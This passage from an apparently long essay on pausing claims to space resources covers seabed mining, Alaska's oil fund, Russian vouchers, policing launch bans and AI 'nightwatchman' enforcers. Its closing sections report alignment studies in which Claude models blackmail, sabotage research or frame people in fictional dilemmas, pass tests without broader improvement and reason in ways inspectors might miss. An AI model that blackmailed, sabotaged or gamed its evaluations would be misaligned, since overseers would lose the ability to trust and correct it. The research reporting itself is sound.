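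Members also considered asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on the duties of countries when others mine outside the system. China suggested asking whether a country that never joined the convention breaks international law by acting alone, and what the Authority could do in response. Many members liked the idea of requesting an opinion but disliked the proposed questions. They agreed only that Malta would collect their views before the next annual session, which ends in late July 2027. The United States may have issued a permit seven months before that session ends.

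The American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise. These are the halves that earlier applicants gave up so that poorer countries would have something left. When a rule reserves resources for latecomers, outsiders can also use it to find them, and the earlier contractors have already done some of the surveying.

A small organisation would have to enforce any decision. The Authority's secretariat has a budget of about $30 million for 2027 and 2028 combined, and 49 members are at least two years behind on their payments. The Authority has no ships, but its members control ports, smelters and markets that a mining company may need. A coalition of conservation groups has suggested that the Authority could blacklist offenders, and has called on members to stop their own citizens and companies from taking part. If enough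 governments did so, a breach could be unprofitable even if it were legal in the United States.

Whether the American move counts as defection depends on what you think the United States had promised. It opposed the 1969 moratorium and never joined the convention, so it is better described as a powerful outsider. In July 2026 its delegates told the Council that the United States had approved no applications. The Metals Company looks more like a defector, because its subsidiaries accepted the Authority's rules in exchange for exclusive rights to explore. The case combines both problems, since the company wants to leave the system and the United States is willing to help it.

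One veteran delegate told the Bulletin that mining without internationally agreed rules would have been inconceivable some years ago but "can no longer be ruled out". The United States never accepted the rule that nobody may take nodules without the Authority's consent, but for now that rule depends on whether the US government grants the permit. The regime could still hold if the government refuses the permit, a court blocks it or the company fails to make money.

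### Alaska's oil fund

Alaska received about $900 million from an auction of oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. Companies still extract the oil, but the fund turns part of the state's income from it into investments that later Alaskans can spend on whatever they choose. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

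The constitution lets the state use the principal only for investments that produce income, and changing that takes two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters. The legislature can spend the accumulated earnings by an ordinary majority, so the political fights have been about the earnings.

Since 1982 Alaska has used part of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to pay every resident an equal annual dividend. People who expect a payment each year watch the fund closely. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the earnings to balance its budget, 83% said no.

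Oil income later fell, and the pressure grew. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by half. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no constitutional right to the dividend. In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings for ordinary government spending and limited the amount withdrawn each year, now to 5% of the fund's average value in recent years. At $80 billion, a 5% draw is $4 billion, or about $5,400 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, and most of the rest paid for public services.

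The limit is an ordinary law that a later legislature could override. The constitution also does not require the state to add to the principal to offset inflation, and in some years the legislature has not done so. Inflation can therefore still reduce what the principal buys, because the strongest legal protection covers only its dollar amount.

Alaska also had to decide who counted as an owner. Its first plan would have paid people $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it favoured long-standing residents over newcomers. Everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, children included, now gets the same amount. Population growth therefore dilutes everyone's share. The dilution is tolerable because people can't copy themselves and moving to Alaska takes effort.

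Nauru had a similar fund without comparable protection. It put income from its phosphate mines into a trust that was worth more than A$1 billion in the early 1990s. Its governments borrowed against the money and lost it on bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. By the mid-2000s, the trust was nearly empty and most of the phosphate was gone. Nauru later became a sponsor of seabed mining.

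### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992, Russia began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell at once. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, suggested that a voucher might eventually be worth two cars. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out most people's savings, and many sold their vouchers for whatever street traders offered.

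Even at $20 each, a fairly high price, the roughly 150 million vouchers were worth $3 billion in total. If people used them to buy about 30% of the companies on offer, they were valuing all of these companies at only $10 billion, though Russia had some of the largest oil, gas and metal reserves in the world. Hardly anyone knew what a share would be worth, or whether a court would protect their claim to it, so people who did know something could buy cheaply.

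This episode only partly supports the critic who cited it as a warning against allowing sales of galaxies, because sales were one of several ways ownership became concentrated. In most companies, managers and workers first took a majority of the shares on special terms, and managers usually controlled the workers' votes. Nearly a third of all vouchers went to investment funds, many of which collapsed or disappeared with the money. Some of the biggest fortunes came later, from auctions in 1995 that did not involve vouchers. One bank ran the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a huge mining company, and won it for about $170 million, rejecting a rival bid of roughly twice as much.

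Czechoslovakia tried something closer to inalienable shares. In 1992, its citizens registered vouchers in their own names. They could not sell the vouchers but could let an investment fund use them. A fund run by the financier Viktor Kožený promised to pay back ten times the registration fee after a year. Other funds made similar offers, and investment funds collected about 72% of the voucher points in the first round. Ownership was formally fairly equal, but a few hundred fund managers controlled most of the votes, and some stripped the companies of their assets.

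Equal shares of distant galaxies would be even harder to value than a Siberian nickel mine was in 1992. A ban on selling them would prevent only the simplest kind of mistake. The rules would also have to stop owners from signing over control, including by leaving the decision to an AI adviser built by someone who wants the galaxy.

### Do freezes last only while claims are worthless?

The cases differ most in what a claim would bring and in who stands outside the agreement.

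| Case | Value of a claim | Cost of access | Visibility of a breach | Power of outsiders | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minerals | Low so far, uncertain later | Very high | High for mining, low for the purpose of surveys | Low; the strongest states are members | Ban in force, with no end date |
| Territory on other worlds | Low so far | Very high | High | Low; the space powers are members | No country has made a claim |
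| Material extracted in space | Low so far | Very high | High near Earth | High; the leading power reads the ban narrowly | 78 countries accept extraction |
| Seabed nodules | Possibly high, still unproven | High but falling | High; ships work in the open | High; the United States never joined | American permit decision pending |
| Alaska's principal | Over $80 billion | Almost none | Complete | None | Intact, apart from inflation |
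| Russian vouchers | High but hard to judge | Almost none | Low for insider deals | Few outsiders; insiders very strong | Ended in 1994, with ownership concentrated |

A cynic could read most of this table as showing that governments give up claims they couldn't profit from anyway and take the promise back when that changes. Fishing in the far north fits this pattern well. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years, when ice covered much of it and nobody fished there. In the central Bering Sea, boats from several countries caught about 1.4 million tonnes of pollock in 1989. Those countries stopped fishing there in 1993, after the stock had collapsed, and it has not recovered.

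The Alaska fund is the clearest exception. It has survived for half a century, even though the money is easy to reach and politicians could gain from spending the principal at any time. But Alaska has courts and police, and no foreign power can take the money. The fund shows that people can restrain themselves when a state already enforces property rights, and claimants in space would have no such state.

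Antarctica offers better counter-evidence involving rival states. Governments clearly valued its territory in the 1950s, since they built bases to support their claims and one of them opened fire, but they still agreed to freeze those claims. Later, when oil made minerals look attractive, the treaty's members first moved towards permitting mining and then banned it. Oil prices had fallen by half in 1986, so members gave up less by banning mining than they would have a few years earlier. But that doesn't explain why Australia and France preferred a ban to a convention that would have kept their options open without any sacrifice.

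The seabed poses a different problem for the cynical explanation. The United States began to break with the regime before anyone had earned money from nodules. Its stated motives include reducing its dependence on rivals for metals, so a claim was worth making partly because a competitor might otherwise control the supply. If "worth making" covers hopes, fears and prestige as well as profits, the explanation becomes hard to refute, because almost any breach will fit it.

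Whether the strongest claimants joined, and on what terms, explains more. In Antarctica, every country able to mount a serious challenge had signed, each had a say over changes, and Article IV protected what each cared about most. On the seabed, the strongest potential miner stayed out and was not bound by the members' later concessions. The space treaty falls in between, because the major powers all joined but the text left extraction undefined, and the leading power could get much of what it wanted through interpretation. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, and powerful countries often join when they have to give up little.

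MacAskill's extrasolar clause would start with the same advantage as the Antarctic and space treaties, because claims on other stars are worth little to governments today. Its drafters could copy the Madrid Protocol and keep the ban in place until a replacement was in force. They would have to define extraction, and get the United States and China to join before making concessions to either. Even then, violations would be harder to stop than on Earth. A country that started mining in Antarctica would need years of supply voyages, and other countries could interfere with each one, whereas a self-copying probe needs no supplies from home after launch.

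## Whether a ban on claims could be policed

Inspectors enforcing a ban on space claims would have to watch data centres, asteroid mines and probes that leave at nearly the speed of light. Jordan Stone, who studies space governance, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of other stars. Breaches become harder to detect and stop as the contest moves outwards.

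### On Earth

A claimant could break a pause on Earth by building more AI systems or automated factories than it had agreed to. If the claimant is a company or a sect, its own government can send inspectors, cut off its electricity and arrest its leaders. If the claimant is a government, only other governments can stop it. They can count its power stations from orbit, but they will struggle to tell what software it is running.

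Rockets are easier to watch. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, says that launch sites are very hard to hide and easy to sabotage. It also suggests international cargo inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The note is about saboteurs who want to fill Earth's orbit with debris, and inspectors would notice hundreds of tons of sand. But a self-copying machine might be much smaller. Armstrong and Sandberg thought 30 grams could be enough, and a smuggler could hide that in almost any satellite.

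### Around the Sun

The smuggled machine would be fairly harmless until it had built mines, factories and solar collectors, perhaps on an asteroid. Its owner could pass this off as an ordinary mining business for a while, since miners need power too. The collectors might be only millimetres thick, so they would be almost invisible edge-on, even through a telescope. If the asteroid stayed on the far side of the Sun, nobody on Earth could see it.

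Secrecy would be hard to keep. Nobody has such machines yet, and developing them might take a research programme larger than Apollo, which rivals would notice. A swarm of collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would take in two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and telescopes could probably detect the heat it gave off as infrared. But by then its owner might be too far ahead. If the collectors double every year, a rival that notices after four years must start with 16 times as many as the owner did to draw level.

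Even with an early warning, rivals would have to decide how to respond. Collecting sunlight is legal, and American law allows asteroid mining. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) says that a claimant has no legal system to use against another that violates its rights in space. Rivals would have to rely on sanctions at home or on force. They could also shade the offender's collectors by building their own closer to the Sun, but the offender could do the same to them, and this could continue until one side's collectors were close enough to melt.

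### Among the stars

A single launch beyond the solar system could be enough to break the ban. The probe's speed largely determines whether anyone would notice it or could catch it. The table gives the probe's kinetic energy per kilogram and the distance at which a pursuer that left ten years later at 99% of the speed of light would catch it.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Energy per kilogram, in tonnes of TNT | Where the pursuer catches up |
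|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 0.1 light years |
| 10% | 110,000 | 1.1 light years |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 10 light years |
| 99% | 130 million | Never |

A 5-kilogram probe at the highest speed would carry about 13 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and its launcher would waste much more as heat. Anyone watching the solar system would probably see the launch, but could do nothing about it afterwards.

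A slow probe presents the opposite problem. Accelerating it to 1% of the speed of light takes only as much energy per kilogram as a very small nuclear weapon releases, and once its engine is off, a small, cold probe is extremely hard to find. But at that speed it would take more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star, so guards could get there first and wait for it. The guards would then have to leave the solar system, which a ban without exceptions would forbid.

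Anyone who already controlled the Sun's energy could prevent launches much more easily. If a rival used a laser to push its probe, the Sun's owner could block the beam. It could also block a beam meant to slow the probe, so the probe would fly past its target. Whoever controls the Sun could therefore also police claims to other stars, whether or not a treaty authorized it to.

### Why punishment comes too late

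Police on Earth usually catch criminals after the crime, and the prospect of punishment deters many people from committing one. In its essay on nightwatchmen, Forethought argues that this cannot work between galaxies. If an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Each would then probably put its resources into its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

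Delays would matter even between neighbouring stars. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes about 17 times as long to reach the nearest star. If settlers there broke a rule, people on Earth would find out 4.2 years later, and their response would take at least another 4.2 years to arrive. By then, an industry that doubled every year would have grown more than 300-fold.

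Forethought thinks star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, this would protect honest settlers, but also anyone who seized a system illegally and had time to fortify it. Enforcers would therefore have to stop a dangerous probe before it left or travel with it.

### Who controls the launch pads

The obvious enforcer before launch is whoever controls access to space, which is increasingly one American company, SpaceX. According to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes of payload to orbit in 2025, or 81% of the world's total. In a Forethought (2026) podcast episode, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

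Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, despite losing an engine on the way up (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). SpaceX plans to put it into routine use later this year (KSL, *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, deploys Starlink satellites*, 2026). Everyone else carried 537 tonnes in 2025, so to reach 99% of actual cargo, SpaceX would still have to carry about 53,000 tonnes a year, 23 times what it carried in 2025. At 150 tonnes a flight, that means nearly one Starship launch a day, and more if other countries expand too.

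Parrack and Davidson also considered whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. It might do so with the interceptors it plans to put in orbit for Golden Dome, its proposed missile shield, since a weapon that can hit a rising missile can probably hit a rising rocket. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. They might act before the shield is finished, because it could also weaken their nuclear deterrents. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

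A cruder method would be to fill low orbits with debris. Forethought calculates in a research note that 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized grains, or about 40 Starship loads, could be enough to hit each departing rocket ten times on average. It would then take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. This worst case assumes that every grain is the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Forethought expects the amount needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, and says thin layered shields could protect rockets from much of the debris.

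Forethought considers a world that agrees to block Earth's orbits with debris because nobody can verify what rockets are carrying. It finds this possible but very implausible, and the debris would also destroy the satellites that help verify arms agreements. It is easier to imagine a claimant using the same method selfishly, by landing a self-sufficient factory on the Moon and then filling Earth's orbit with debris to have the rest of the solar system to itself. Other countries would have strong reasons to attack its launch sites before it finished.

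The country best able to enforce a ban on launches is therefore also the one best placed to break it. The condition for holding back requires each of two equal claimants to face at least a 53% chance of being stopped. American control of the launch pads might raise that chance to nearly 100% for China while leaving it close to zero for the United States. The pause would then last until an American government no longer wanted it. The recent change of course on seabed mining suggests that such preferences can shift quickly.

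The American government might not fully control its enforcer either. In a working paper described by Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the economist Alessio Terzi compares SpaceX with the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule parts of India. During a dispute with President Trump in 2025, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would effectively have cut the government off from the International Space Station.

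Controlling Earth's launch pads also loses its value once there are factories off Earth. By the figures in Forethought's note, a kilogram needs less than a tenth as much energy to escape the Moon as to reach low orbit from Earth. Inspectors could watch lunar launches too, but only if the owner let them or someone could force the owner to. A ban enforced at the launch pad would therefore have to cover space industry from the start, while the builders still depended on supplies from Earth.

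### An enforcer on every probe

Once settlement is allowed, Forethought would put the enforcer on board. Forethought calls it a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

Suppose the crystal group legally sends a probe to a star it owns. The probe must carry a superintelligent nightwatchman as a condition of leaving. After the probe arrives, the nightwatchman makes sure it remains more powerful than anyone else in the colony. This may require it to monitor new industry and check that any new superintelligent systems are on its side or unable to interfere with it.

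The group can then fill the system with crystals, because the nightwatchman enforces only a short universal code. Colonists may not seize other people's resources, create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that could destroy the universe. Destroying the universe might be physically possible through vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle inside it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilisation with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately.

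The nightwatchman lets the group send a probe onwards only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys any rules against wasteful racing. Colonists could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts with people around other stars, which would solve the problem of Andy cheating Earl from another galaxy. Forethought is less sure whether nightwatchmen should collect taxes for shared projects. If people voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, a legitimate authority would send an update to every nightwatchman within reach.

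Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves might travel without a nightwatchman. But the system has to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for the stars or destroy them. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up, or might find a colony strong enough to defeat it. Nobody knows how capable a probe would have to be to pose that danger.

Forethought therefore suggests delaying launches until people have had enough time to reflect on the nightwatchman's design and rules. It may also be worth waiting until technology is close to its limits, when people would know better which dangers to guard against. Even a short code raises hard questions. To prevent astronomical suffering, a nightwatchman must be able to tell which digital minds suffer, and the undecided group is still debating that.

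The proposal offers a safer way to end a ban on launches, but it needs the ban to be in place first and someone else to police it. It would also protect whatever division of resources people had settled on, so if the crystal group had bought half the galaxy before anyone left, the nightwatchmen would defend its ownership.

### What the nightwatchman would cost

Forethought concedes that the scheme would itself be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress and innovation. If it were too narrow or too easy to change, somebody would find a loophole or rewrite it. Forethought suggests that the scheme may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives include one AI system making every important decision around every star.

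Surveillance would have to be extensive. A nightwatchman might need to watch every large industrial facility in its system. Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, but hopes that monitoring individuals would be unnecessary. Monitoring could vary with the danger. A few people who dodged a galactic tax would do little harm, but the nightwatchman would have to catch every attempt to trigger vacuum decay.

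The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a nightwatchman, the chance of any particular one ever failing would have to be far below one in 100 billion, and lower still to cover the other reachable galaxies. The standard could be lower for theft, because nearby nightwatchmen might contain a thief, but a single failure to prevent vacuum decay would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

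If every nightwatchman were identical, a single bug could endanger every colony. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design was bad. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, the chance that every colony is exposed is 1%. With ten designs split equally among the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%, but a single flaw would expose only a tenth of the colonies. Variety is therefore better if a rogue colony can harm only itself, but much worse if it can destroy the universe.

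Forethought would not trust any present government with this kind of power. It thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks one day. But it "would probably oppose" a nightwatchman without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can give such a guarantee for any advanced AI system today.

### The enforcement paradox

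To prevent every launch for a thousand years, an authority would have to be stronger than anyone it supervised, and it would need more power if claimants had more to gain by defecting. An authority that strong could decide the future by itself and close off the options the ban was meant to protect.

Distrust of the authority could also break the pause. Claimants who expected it to become oppressive would have a reason to launch before it was ready, and others might think it too weak and try to disarm dangerous rivals themselves. The authority might also restrict the debate. If researchers found a cheap way to build a fast probe, the authority would want to keep the discovery secret, even though people deciding what to do with the stars would need to know how easily others could reach them.

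One reply is to give the enforcer a mandate that expires. Forethought recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A ban that lapses rewards whoever blocks its renewal, so the ban could continue and only the enforcer's appointment would end. But the outgoing enforcer would still have to hand over its power, and nobody else would be strong enough to force it to.

Engineers might be able to build an AI enforcer that reliably shut itself down. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch off after people have settled every reachable star system, ideally once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, although nothing would prevent astronomical suffering within that galaxy. By Ord's figures, the wait could be as long as 150 billion years. The Milky Way and its nearest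 neighbours will never drift apart, so their nightwatchmen would have no natural switch-off date.

Another reply is to give the enforcer a narrow task. An agency that only had to stop fast self-copying probes would need to watch launchers, very large power supplies and the factories that could make them, but it wouldn't need to read anyone's messages. Inspectors might use a sealed device that revealed only whether a cargo contained self-copying machines. This is a form of structured transparency, an approach to monitoring that Forethought mentions as a model for the nightwatchman. Giving the enforcer a narrow task works less well if 30-gram replicators are possible, because inspectors would then want to search small workshops too. An agency strong enough to shut down a superpower's launchers could also give itself new tasks later.

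Splitting the job among several enforcers deals with that danger more directly. Suppose inspectors from three rival powers check every launch, and any of them can stop it. If each has an 80% chance of finding a hidden probe and their mistakes are independent, at least one will find it more than 99% of the time. That exceeds even the 89.5% detection rate needed to deter each of ten equal claimants. The drawbacks are that any one power could block harmless missions, and that all three could agree to divide the stars among themselves and keep everyone else at home.

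A probe could use a similar arrangement, with two nightwatchmen of different designs that would both have to approve any onward launch. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. But designers who use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be higher. The two systems would also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger could overrule the other.

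The same is true of the three powers. A country with 99% of the world's launch capacity has little reason to respect a veto the others can't enforce. Forethought wants to stop any single country from becoming dominant after advanced AI arrives, perhaps by developing the technology in a multinational project or by giving democracies outside the United States a larger part in making computer chips. It warns that such measures could contribute to an arms race. For now, several countries could destroy a launch site, so even the strongest has some reason to accept inspectors from the others. A country would have much less reason to accept them once it had factories in space that could build and launch probes without help from Earth.

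## Whether waiting would make complex values specifiable

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Proponents of a pause have at least three kinds of progress in mind, and each would end the pause at a different point.

People might come to agree about values, at least enough to decide together how to use the galaxies. They might still disagree but learn to write down a set of values so well that an AI system far from Earth could follow the text without losing anything important. Or they might build AI systems that can work out what people would want after enough thought, so that nobody would have to finish thinking or write the values down first.

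A treaty would have to name one of these end points. A government that had agreed to wait for a worldwide consensus would object if engineers declared the pause over because their AI system had passed an exam.

### Whether people would come to agree

In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The experiment, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, which measures what a representative sample thinks before and after studying and discussing a subject. The voters read balanced briefing papers, debated 47 policy proposals in moderated small groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

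Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them sharply. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from about 83% to 59%. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

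So a few days of good discussion can move people even on questions where party loyalty is strong. But the two parties still disagreed, though less than before, and the questions were about policy, where a fact about costs can change someone's mind without changing their goals. Nobody asked the voters whether a digital mind counts as a person. The result is also hard to extend to a debate lasting centuries, because it depended on the organisers being fair. Over 300 years, whoever writes the briefing papers may have more influence than any participant.

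Philosophers have argued about values for centuries and still disagree about moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's PhilPapers surveys, the share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism rose from 56% in 2009 to 62% in 2020. The first survey had 931 respondents from leading departments, and the second had 1,785 from a wider group. If the rise were a trend and continued at the same rate, all philosophers would be moral realists by about 2090, but they could still disagree about what morality requires.

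Philosophers surveyed in 2020 disagreed about which moral theory is right. About 32% favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, 31% consequentialism, which judges them by results, and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some accepted more than one. They also disagreed about whether someone who uploaded their mind to a computer would survive, with 27% saying the person would survive and 54% saying they would die. A group that had held its resource allocation open would need to answer that question before it filled a galaxy with digital people.

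The surveys cover only eleven years, and philosophers have a professional incentive to disagree. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that non-religious ethics was still a very young subject, and the surveys don't rule out that a few more centuries would settle a great deal. But they do suggest that specialists don't come to agree on their own within a decade, which makes it hard to defend a 20-year pause by predicting consensus.

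### Why more thinking could push people apart

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt that people would come to agree on values even with unlimited time. People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good for people and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences are can both support building a hospital. Once each can design minds from scratch, the first might fill a galaxy with uniformly blissful beings who have hardly any preferences to satisfy.

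The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. How fast they separate depends on what guides them. If every step were random, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a thousand-year pause would scatter people's views ten times as widely as a ten-year pause. If good arguments pulled everyone towards the same place, the distance would eventually level off or shrink.

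That suggests a way to test whether people were really converging. Several groups with different starting views could deliberate separately, and observers could check every few decades whether the groups had moved closer. Agreement inside a single conversation would be weaker evidence because people conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. One of the separated groups might come back hostile, a risk that Christiano raised about Alice and Bob.

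MacAskill and Moorhouse expect problems whether or not there are moral truths to discover. If there are, the truth may seem so alien to most people that they won't act on it, or would prefer not to learn it. Without moral truths, nothing makes different people reach the same conclusions when they reflect. Two people might both become utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently. Each might then think that the other's plan for billions of galaxies would waste nearly all of them.

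This argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. Anyone who thinks that many different societies would be nearly as good as possible can be more hopeful about a pause, because far less agreement would be needed. The essay's other worry, that people may not want to follow where reflection leads, doesn't depend on this assumption. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people could use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

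### Bargaining without agreement

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority wants the greatest possible total of happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups could also use the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build one society whose members had both.

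Trade does much less for groups that always want more. A sect devoted to a different crystal would gain almost nothing from a deal with the crystal group, since the same atoms can't form both crystals and the two groups could only divide the matter between them. Forethought fears that such goals will become more common as people get richer, because once someone has every ordinary comfort, the wishes left over are the ones that more resources can always help satisfy, such as having more copies of oneself. These wishes need not be generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of the income their wealth could produce.

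For the same reason, people could demand more in a deal if it is delayed. People who are poor by future standards might give up distant galaxies in exchange for safety, a long life and a share of the wealth on Earth. A thousand years later, their descendants might already have all of that and want the galaxies. This counts against waiting until the end of a long reflection to divide up space.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who do care handed over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied this problem closely, but they think that on many moral views even a small number of threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the good in the future. Any pause meant to end in a bargain would need rules against extortion before the bargaining began.

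If those rules existed, a bargain would be easier to recognise than a consensus, because nobody would have to certify that people share the same values. The parties would end the pause by signing, and the remaining dispute would be about who counts as a party. That dispute could be serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if only a few people hold power, the best moral views may not be represented among them.

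### Whether a text can carry the values

Under the second end point, a group writes down its own values, and its share of the pause ends when an AI system can follow the text. This doesn't require people to agree. AI companies already write such texts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It is the final authority on what Anthropic intends, but the company warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

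The text doesn't try to settle every case. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) accepts that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in the millions of conversations people have with Claude each day. The company had earlier found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's answers. It hopes Claude will use good judgement in cases the text doesn't cover. If that judgement turns out to be poor, Anthropic can retrain Claude, which it could not do with a probe in another galaxy.

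Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested documents of this kind with invented requests that force a model to choose between two values, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. The same method could help decide when a text is ready. If rival groups kept inventing hard cases and almost none of the new ones exposed a fault, that would be decent evidence of the text's completeness, at least for cases people can imagine.

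A complete text would still have to govern what the system does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training good behaviour into older Claude models. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

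| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI system behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

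The last row is the most encouraging because Claude only advised users on their dilemmas in those examples, yet the training changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma of its own. The quality of the advice was crucial. When researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

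But practice on dilemmas similar to the test's improved the test score without improving the results of a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had practiced this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. A claimant who trained its system for the inspectors' test could therefore pass and launch with an untrustworthy system. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits can't rule out that a model would choose catastrophic action in some situation they haven't tried.

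It can also be hard to tell from good behaviour which values a system has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Two models shown the same examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on first, so the examples alone were not enough to predict a model's values.

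Seven months after the results in the table, Lindsey (2026) gave a more cautious view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. The training carried over from giving advice to acting in a fictional office, but those tasks are fairly similar, and running a settlement around another star is much less like anything in the training data. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Inspectors who rely on reading that reasoning could miss more as models improve.

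AI systems can already speed up some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults have benchmarks for testing whether a fix works, but no similar test exists for whether a text contains everything its authors care about. Automation may therefore help the crystal group sooner than the undecided group, because the crystal group's whole goal resembles a benchmark.

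At present, the company that writes a model's values also trains the model and decides when it is ready. Rivals waiting for permission to launch would not accept this. They would want independent examiners, tests the claimant had never seen, and probably the right to add some tests of their own. Even then, examiners could certify only that a system had behaved well in every situation they had tried, including simulated ones, and they could not test it for a million years.

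### Letting AI work out what people would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described a goal for AI called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it, but it is in box B. A helper who knew this and cared about what Fred wanted would give him box B.

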